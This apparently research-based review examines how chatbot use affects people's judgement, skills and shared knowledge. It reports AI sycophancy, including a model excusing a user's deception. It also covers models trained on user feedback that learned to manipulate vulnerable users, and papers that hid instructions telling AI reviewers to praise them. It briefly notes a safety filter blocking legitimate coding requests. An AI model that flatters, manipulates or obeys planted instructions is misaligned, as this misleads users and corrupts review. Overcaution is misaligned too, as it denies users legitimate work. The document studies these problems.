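| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
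| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again. They trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much, so labelling advice as AI-written may offer little protection.

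Users apparently couldn't tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable, partly because it seldom told them outright that they were right, according to Stanford University (2026), where Cheng works. One user, who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the user's actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

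The main weakness of the experiments is that they compare approval with disapproval, rather than with neutral advice or no advice. In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If they would have put themselves at 4.7 without a chat, approval caused only half of the gap and disapproval caused the rest. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a fair comparison hard to design.

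Nobody established who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have misled some people. The live chat still shows that a chatbot's hidden instructions can change how people view their own conduct, in this case by about one point on a seven-point scale after a single conversation. It doesn't show how long the change lasted or whether anyone made amends in real life.

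Another difficulty is deciding how much agreement is too much. Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 models sided with the user in 51 percent of disputes where the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. In their reply to Shaoshuai Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect a different amount of agreement in each role.

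### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of repeated chatbot use. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

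| Outcome and scale | Expressive voice compared with text, in points | Regression coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Time with other people (0–5) | +0.03, not significant | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The type of chatbot made little difference. The small differences between types aren't purely a result of random assignment, because the analysis compares people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, and the expressive voice led people to spend more time with it (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones did (0.03 points), but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (0.06 points).

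People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, even after accounting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and therefore used ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the slight average falls in loneliness and in time spent with other people. Those falls might have been seasonal.

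In the trial, emotional dependence means needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it. A person can be dependent in this sense and still make her own decisions, so the trial doesn't measure whether ChatGPT replaced anyone's judgement. The five-day Google DeepMind study comes closer to measuring this, because it recorded a growing willingness to take a chatbot's advice. *Who's in Charge?* cites a later randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing from sustained use.

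### Chosen and regretted reliance

People may have good reasons to defer to a chatbot. A tenant who dreads conflict may prefer a letter the chatbot wrote to her own, and a man with two jobs may not want to spend his Sunday comparing pension plans. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high approval of risky conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer" rather than a weakness in short-term ratings.

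Opus's instructions classify a conversation as moderate risk if the user asks what to do roughly three or more times and receives specific recommendations. One example is an applicant who asks whether to apply for a job, what to write in the cover letter and what to wear to the interview. Many people would ask a well-informed friend the same questions, and the moderate category probably includes many such cases.

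Another part of the instructions makes a more useful distinction, between applying a user's values and introducing values she may not share. Claude does the first if it recommends a job because the user said she values stability, and the second if it recommends the job because it pays more, when she never said that money mattered most to her.

Researchers could test for disempowerment by asking people what matters to them before they consult a chatbot, then comparing their answers with what they decide. A mismatch wouldn't prove it, because good advice can also change someone's mind. It would be more worrying if people abandoned their decision after learning how the advice was produced. Cheng and colleagues collected ratings from their live-chat participants, and only then told them that the chatbot's stance was part of the experiment. Repeating the questions then would have shown how many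 participants still stood by their answers.

Regret among people who follow a chatbot's advice also has to be compared with regret among people who decide for themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 people who send a chatbot's message to a former partner regret it. If 30 of 100 people who write their own message regret theirs, the chatbot has reduced regret, even though all 20 people's regret is real. People rarely regret false beliefs, so researchers would have to check whether those beliefs are true.

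Reliance is also more clearly a choice if people have tried the alternative. A company could give users, in random order, a month with a chatbot that answers immediately and a month with one that first asks what they care about, then let them choose. If most chose immediate answers and still endorsed their decisions a year later, their deference would look reasonable. If they later regretted those decisions, a thumbs-up rating would be a poor guide to what they wanted.

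## Do people lose the skills they would need to take the work back?

Beginners tend to learn less when a language model gives them the answers, but hints or explanations seem to do much less harm. There is little evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. In a 2026 trial, senior patent lawyers who had used a model for three months did better than their colleagues on a later task done without the model. The trial was too short to show the effects of years of delegation.

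### Forgetting, failing to learn, and relying on the tool

Suppose an accountant makes more mistakes after her firm introduces a model. She may have forgotten rules she used to know. If she is new to the job, she may never have learned them. Or she may know the rules but have stopped applying them because she expects the model to be right. In that case she would recover as soon as she worked without it, whereas an accountant who never learned the rules would need training before the firm could take the work back. Each problem needs a different kind of study to detect it:

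| Problem | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| An existing skill fades | Test experienced people without the tool before and after months of use, and compare them with similar people who didn't use it |
| A beginner never acquires the skill | Randomly give the tool to some learners, then test everyone without it |
| A person does worse only while relying on the tool | Compare people who have the tool with people who don't, then remove it and see whether the first group recovers |

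In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people with a faulty chatbot were less accurate than people without one. Those experiments measured harm from relying on a tool, while most of the experiments below concern learning.

### School mathematics and fractions

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots built on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. About 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse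 on tests* gives the results relative to the textbook group:

| Chatbot | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

From the practice work alone, both chatbots would have seemed to help. The hints largely prevented the harm, but students who received them learned no more than students with a textbook, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. The material was new to the students, so the trial measures a failure to learn, not the loss of a skill.

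Unaided performance can fall after much shorter use. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had American adults work on fraction problems online, some with an AI assistant that already had each answer. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. In the first experiment, people who had used AI got 57 percent of these right, compared with 74 percent for those who hadn't, and they skipped problems almost twice as often.

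That gap is probably too large. The researchers removed people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This cutoff and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and 6 of the 191 with it. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, used a test beforehand to remove those who couldn't do basic fractions. In that experiment, the scores were 71 and 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

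People who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications scored 76 percent. But those who ignored the assistant scored 89 percent, well above the group that never had one. Ignoring the assistant can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in similar ways.

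People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the lower scores more likely reflect missed practice, or annoyance at losing the assistant in a task that paid nothing extra for correct answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning on the job in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 working programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used, and randomly gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. The programmers took a quiz without AI immediately afterward.

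The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged about 65 percent. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but this could easily be due to chance. The quiz scores differed most on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how to debug.

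The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
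| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, so they learned roughly as much as those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. The groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers already. Still, the two people with the highest scores had the model write their code, as the delegators did. The main difference was that they asked about the code afterwards.

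Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after a task may not predict long-term skill. The company supported the research and sells a coding agent, but it published a result that doesn't favour that product, so bias towards the product is less of a concern.

In Shen and Tamkin's two pilot studies, about 35 and 25 percent of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. To prevent this, the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use AI for the final problems, but some may have used it for answers that the study counted as unaided.

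### Longer records of practice

Records from learning platforms cover years instead of minutes, but researchers usually have to guess who used AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He looked for more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick corrections, a pattern that AI help would probably leave.

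After ChatGPT's release, most users with a stronger version of this pattern improved more slowly. An increase in the pattern of one standard deviation, a measure of how much users typically differ, went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6 percent of the average gain. Users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person showed no clear slowdown. At one of these contests, teams whose members had begun in the AI era scored somewhat higher if their practice had moved towards the pattern, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

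Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who let it practise for them. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The pattern became more common, but its growth didn't closely follow the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so it may partly reflect something else. Codeforces also doesn't supervise its own contests, so if heavy AI users cheated in them, their ratings would overstate their skill and hide some of the loss.

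*PAUSE* (2026) cites similar evidence from an adaptive tutor, a program that adjusts exercises to each student. The analysis covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered.

### Brain recordings and self-reports

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 MIT preprint, reports an experiment that recorded brain activity while 54 people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Weaker connectivity during the task is unsurprising if ChatGPT did much of the writing, and it doesn't show that anyone became less able to write.

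The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a final session in which participants who had previously used ChatGPT wrote without it and were still less engaged. Only 18 participants remained by then, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative interpretation of the results.

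Surveys are even weaker evidence, because people may not know whether their abilities have changed. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin point out that such a survey can't establish that AI caused a decline. Someone who puts less effort into a routine email may be saving that effort for harder work.

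One recruiter interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said that his team ranked candidates badly because it had used an AI-written scoring guide without reviewing it. This might have been carelessness rather than lost skill, since the team could perhaps have spotted the problem if it had looked. Other recruiters in the study used AI to learn new things.

### Lawyers who did better without the tool afterwards

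The patent trial is the strongest test of professionals so far. MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Lawyers with an AI drafting tool wrote better drafts, as judged by independent lawyers who didn't know who had used it. After 90 days the gain was 0.38 standard deviations, which means the average draft written with the tool was better than about 65 percent of those written without AI.

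The lawyers later reviewed a patent application without AI. Those who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than those who hadn't, according to the newsletter The Signal. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience accounted for most of this gain. Junior lawyers who had used the tool did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, but more of them did either well or poorly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster and replaced learning for others.

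Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the trial. If those who found the tool useless were more likely to leave, the results would exaggerate its benefits. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), assigned a third of participants to work without AI, which would leave only about 30 of them at the end to compare with both juniors and seniors. Google paid for the study, and the firms draft patents for Google.

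A shorter experiment with 91 law students found a benefit for less experienced people too. Bednar and colleagues had some of the students use AI to summarise legal materials. These students wrote better summaries in less time, then outperformed the others when everyone applied the rules without AI, according to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, attributes this to a better understanding of the rules, as reported in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* But when students used AI to revise their work, it improved weak texts and made strong ones worse.

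The law students may have gained when the Turkish students didn't because the two groups delegated different work. The Turkish students had the chatbot solve the kind of problem that was on the test, while the law students had AI prepare the material but still had to practise applying it themselves. The law students were also more advanced. Their experiment was too brief to show how they would do after years of such help.

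Benefits can also last in other fields. The support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study stayed faster when their AI tool was down. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 extra rating points a year, mostly at lower levels, according to research Yao cites. But a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move.

### A comparison from medicine

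A study of Polish endoscopists is the main real-world evidence that experienced professionals may lose a skill. The doctors used AI software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel; it was not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

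The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

The fall may have other causes. Patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the season may have mattered too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The study also found no significant fall in adenomas per examination or in the detection of advanced growths, which is hard to explain if doctors had become less skilled.

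A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. They counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
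|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

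The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the doctors had come to rely on the software but could still do without it. Testing this would require following the same doctors while they use the software and after they stop.

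### When does losing a skill matter?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the thin evidence of deskilling with a large body of reassuring research on earlier technologies. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because programmers may no longer need to remember the exact spelling of every command. They tested whether people could understand code and find errors in it.

Yao accepts that losing a routine skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. A firm that could switch to another model during an outage might not need staff who can draft a contract from scratch, but it would still need someone who can recognise a bad one.

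Skilled people can also lose their understanding of a particular piece of work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* explains the software researcher Storey's term "cognitive debt", which means a team's declining shared understanding of its own program. Even an excellent programmer hired to repair such a program must first work out how it fits together. Bun's developers largely avoided this problem because their new version kept the old one's structure.

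### Why checking can require the same skill

Some checks need little expertise. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a cited case exists, and a program can run thousands of tests on new code. But deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes legal knowledge, and to notice that a contract is missing a clause, a reviewer has to know what a complete contract would contain.

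Lawyers traditionally acquire this knowledge by doing the work. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, describes how they follow citations from case to case, find unexpected connections and gradually build a mental map of the law. A reviewer instead receives material that someone or something else has selected and organised, so she may assess five cases without learning that a sixth contradicts them.

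The experiments support part of this argument. Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost most in debugging, the skill they would need to catch a model's mistakes, but the quiz didn't ask them to review a model's work on a real project. The patent trial came closer because its unaided task was a review, and the senior lawyers improved on it. Delegation may therefore be a greater threat to people who haven't yet learned to check work than to those who have. AI reviewers might take over much of the checking, though someone would still need to judge whether they were reliable.

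### Fewer beginners today, fewer experts later

Senior leaders at large law firms worry that juniors will skip the stage where they used to develop judgement by reviewing large numbers of documents. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* (2026) describes interviews with 16 of these leaders. AI now does much of this review, and firms may push juniors into harder work before they are ready. The firms are putting more emphasis on critical thinking, but the report doesn't claim that any has solved the problem.

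Junior lawyers do much of the checking of AI's work, according to Realtid's *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI*. Yet the 100 largest American law firms hired 4,613 new graduates in 2025, 22 percent fewer than the year before. These figures don't show that AI caused the fall. The 19 percent employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI is also descriptive, as InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) notes. Freelancers have no employer to train them, and *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that falling demand leaves them less time to learn in depth, but it doesn't measure a loss of skill.

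A fall in hiring takes years to affect the supply of experts. Suppose a profession has 100 senior members and 10 retire each year. It hires 20 beginners a year, and half of them become senior after seven years, which is enough to replace those who retire. If it starts hiring 16 beginners a year instead, the number of senior members stays at 100 for seven years, then falls by two a year because only eight people become senior. Hiring more beginners at that point would take another seven years to help.

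The profession could make up the difference by keeping 10 of every 16 beginners instead of 10 of every 20. It might also need fewer experts if models became more reliable. Training people faster would help only once, because a few groups of beginners would become experts sooner but the number entering each year would stay the same. A firm can recruit from its competitors, and nearly half of the associates that American firms hired in 2025 came from another firm, but this doesn't add anyone to the profession.

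Schools and employers can at least find out whether beginners are learning. An MIT committee that Yao cites suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments if the course's main assessment prohibits it. An employer could have trainees review a document before they see the model's comments. Nobody has yet shown that this produces better reviewers, but the employer would see which trainees can find mistakes by themselves.

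## Does delegation make further delegation harder to refuse or reverse?

Delegation can make further delegation harder to refuse. The clearest example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answered one another's questions until many of them began asking chatbots instead. Competition, the volume of machine-written text and the way companies train models could have a similar effect, but the evidence covers only some steps of each process. People's ability to reverse delegation is largely untested, because other models usually remained available when one disappeared, and failures that affected several at once lasted only hours.

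### Competition

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition can push firms to delegate, and that each firm that does so adds to the pressure on those that haven't. Employees can face the same pressure if managers base everyone's targets on what AI users achieve.

Some employers have made it risky for staff to refuse to use AI. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that teams asking for more people first had to show why AI couldn't do the work, and that performance reviews would cover AI use. In August, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had fired engineers who missed a deadline to start using AI coding tools and had no good reason. Workers can therefore lose their jobs for refusing, but competition may not have caused these orders, since an executive may simply believe in the technology.

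Workers describe similar pressure. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea were asked to work without language models for four days. Participants saw the models as necessary for staying competitive, and one graduate student said that even his professor had told him to use one to get paperwork over with. The study can't show how common this pressure is, because it had only ten participants, all chosen for their heavy use.

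In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of employees who used AI at work admitted to concealing it or presenting its output as their own. Hidden use can make a colleague who works unaided look slow for no apparent reason. In a smaller poll by the recruitment company Howdy.com, about one in six workers said they sometimes pretended to use AI. Pretending is an easy way to refuse, but it makes AI look more popular than it is and may encourage managers to demand more of it.

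Habit can also make people unwilling to stop delegating, even when they have no rivals to keep up with. The developers who held back tasks from METR's second trial were paid by the hour, so they would not have lost pay by working more slowly. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Competitive pressure to delegate is limited mainly because delegation doesn't always help a firm compete. If a model saves little time or its mistakes drive customers away, a firm that refuses it may do better than its rivals. A firm may also have an advantage that a model can't supply. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) studied automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the number of accounts exploiting price differences between exchanges rose from 914 to 3,749, and the 50 busiest accounts' share of these trades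 fell from 80 to 50 percent. In a kind of trading that requires early access to other people's orders, the number of accounts fell from 207 to 133. One would expect this pattern if AI had made trading software cheaper to write, but the records don't show who used AI.

Workers can also negotiate limits collectively. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood writers won a contract that prevents studios from requiring them to use AI. A rule like this weakens the competitive pressure because it binds the major studios, so none can gain an advantage over the others by imposing AI on its writers.

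### Volume

A language model lets someone write ten applications in the time one used to take, but reviewers have no more time to read them. If reviewers use a model to keep up, applicants have less reason to write carefully for a human reader and may delegate more of the writing, which then gives reviewers even more text to read.

Several institutions have already received more submissions than they could handle. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, announced in July 2025 that it would accept at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. It had found that some researchers were using AI to submit large numbers of applications, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. In October 2025, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position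 papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. It said it was receiving too many because language models had made them easy to produce.

Volunteers who maintain free software have the same problem. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, and the project paid people who reported security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5 percent of all reports described a real flaw. Volunteers can spend hours ruling out a false report. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

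There is also evidence that readers delegate. Pangram estimated that models wrote a fifth of one conference's peer reviews, and the software firm that He and colleagues followed used automated code review. It is less clear that this makes writers delegate more. Some writers do adapt to machine readers. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments. The authors tried to manipulate a model that they expected to read their work, but they may have written the papers themselves.

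An institution can break the loop by reducing what it has to read, as the National Institutes of Health, arXiv and curl did. These measures let people keep doing the reading, but they also affect honest contributors. A scientist with seven good proposals has to drop one, and a skilled security researcher may no longer be able to afford to examine curl.

### Stack Overflow and shared knowledge

A programmer who asks a question on Stack Overflow creates a public page that helps others with the same problem and provides training data for models. If she asks a chatbot instead, the answer stays in a private conversation. As fewer people post, those who would rather ask another person get fewer and slower answers, which gives them a reason to use a chatbot too.

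The first step of this loop has good support. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. It subtracted the change on those sites to remove causes that affected all of them, and estimated that ChatGPT's release reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16 percent. The version published in 2024, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, puts the reduction at 25 percent within six months. Average post quality, measured by users' votes, did not change noticeably, so the site was not just losing its worst questions.

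The decline has continued. Users asked fewer than 4,000 questions on Stack Overflow in December 2025, compared with around 200,000 a month at the site's peak in 2014. ChatGPT did not cause all of the decline, because the number of questions had been falling for years before its release. But somebody who wants an answer from a person on the site is now much worse off than in 2022, partly because other people delegated their questions to language models.

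People left even though early chatbots were often wrong. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) cites a study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. In that study, 52 percent of the answers were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Later models are much better at programming, so these figures are a historical baseline.

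Communities with stronger social ties may hold up better. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no comparable decline in programmers' discussions on Reddit, where people also come for conversation. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study 88,022 GitHub users, and estimated that access to the chatbot increased their knowledge sharing by 9.6 percent, possibly because it saved them time they could spend helping others.

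### When does training on machine-written text damage a model?

If people publish less of their own writing and more model output, later models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that this can make models progressively worse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes an unusual bug, and a model trained on those documents generates 1,000 new ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of describing it. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the new documents will mention the bug. If none do, the next model can't learn about it from those documents alone.

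The damage depends heavily on whether developers keep the original human text. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, retaining a tenth of it made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed the difference mathematically for a simple statistical model. Let $e$ be the error that one round of training adds. If each generation learns only from the previous generation's output, the error after $n$ generations is

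$$E_{\text{replace}} = n\,e$$

If each generation instead learns from the original data and all the output since, the error stays below a fixed limit:

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} \le e\left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,e$$

After ten generations, the error is $10e$ in the first case and at most about $1.55e$ in the second. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. AI companies have good reason to keep their old human data, so complete collapse is unlikely.

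Old data doesn't cover new software, however. If a library comes out in 2027 and nobody discusses its bugs in public, models will have to learn about them from its documentation, from running the code, or from users' conversations with chatbots. Any model developer can use the first two sources, but the conversations belong to whichever company runs the chatbot. A move from public forums to private chats could therefore also make it harder for new suppliers to compete.

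### Training on approval

Companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and users tended to give higher-than-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them. If training rewards answers that make decisions for users, the next model may give more of them, and users may get used to letting it decide. This loop would make delegation more tempting, while competition and the decline of Stack Overflow put people who refuse it at a greater disadvantage.

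Training on user ratings can push a model in the wrong direction. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally.

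The withdrawn update is also evidence of pressure in the other direction, since public complaints and the company's concern for its reputation led it to reverse the change. Anthropic has trained newer models to be less sycophantic, and the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither favoured nor penalised disempowering answers. But companies are more likely to notice crude flattery than a confident recommendation that the user asked for and liked.

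### One supplier or the whole technology?

A firm can depend on one company's model, on language models in general, or on both. What happens when its usual model fails depends on whether another model is available and whether its staff can still do the work:

| | Another model is available | No model is available |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can do the work | They can switch or take the work back | They take the work back, probably more slowly |
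| Staff can't do the work | The work moves to the other model | The work stops |

If a model fails and another is available, a firm may switch to it whether or not its staff could take the work back. An observer would learn whether they could only if every usable model failed.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the beginning of April 2023, and the service returned at the end of the month. In their first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian developers released about 50 percent less software in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. The drop applied only to users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

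Their 2024 paper replaced that analysis. It compares Italian GitHub users with those in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 in all. The ban had no significant effect on overall output, but it lowered the chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4 percent. Users with newer accounts became about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down, though ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

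*Beyond Code* reached a different conclusion from the same ban, estimating that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 percent. Even if that estimate is right, work continued during the ban. The ban was also a weak test of whether people could do without the technology, because it came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have become dependent on it. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, and interest in tools that disguise a user's location rose sharply, so some evaded the ban.

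### Models that users wanted back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

These users had access to a newer model from the same company and still wanted the old one. They were attached to a particular model, which a competitor can't easily replace. Somebody who uses a model to summarise reports has less reason to care which one it is. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company disrupted users' relationships with AI companions, on 19 platforms including ChatGPT.

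Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn more broadly. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released the model, the American government ordered the company to deny access to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it removed Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Fable 5 returned after 19 days with a new safety filter that sometimes blocked legitimate coding requests.

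Users had worked with Fable 5 for only a few days and could go back to Anthropic's older models, so the suspension is weak evidence about dependence on AI in general. But it shows that a government can remove a model from customers around the world without warning. Suppliers can also restrict access through pricing. Anthropic planned to charge subscribers separately for each use of Fable 5 from 8 July, but postponed the change after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). By 20 July it had included the model in its Max and Team Premium plans, with reduced limits, while other subscribers had to buy credits. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reports that demand had exceeded Anthropic's expectations.

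### What happens during an outage?

Wu's registry covers 5,868 outages at 30 AI and internet companies from January 2025 to October 2026. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, disruptions to developers' services that lasted between one and 24 hours added up to roughly 5 percent of that period, though many services still work partially during a disruption.

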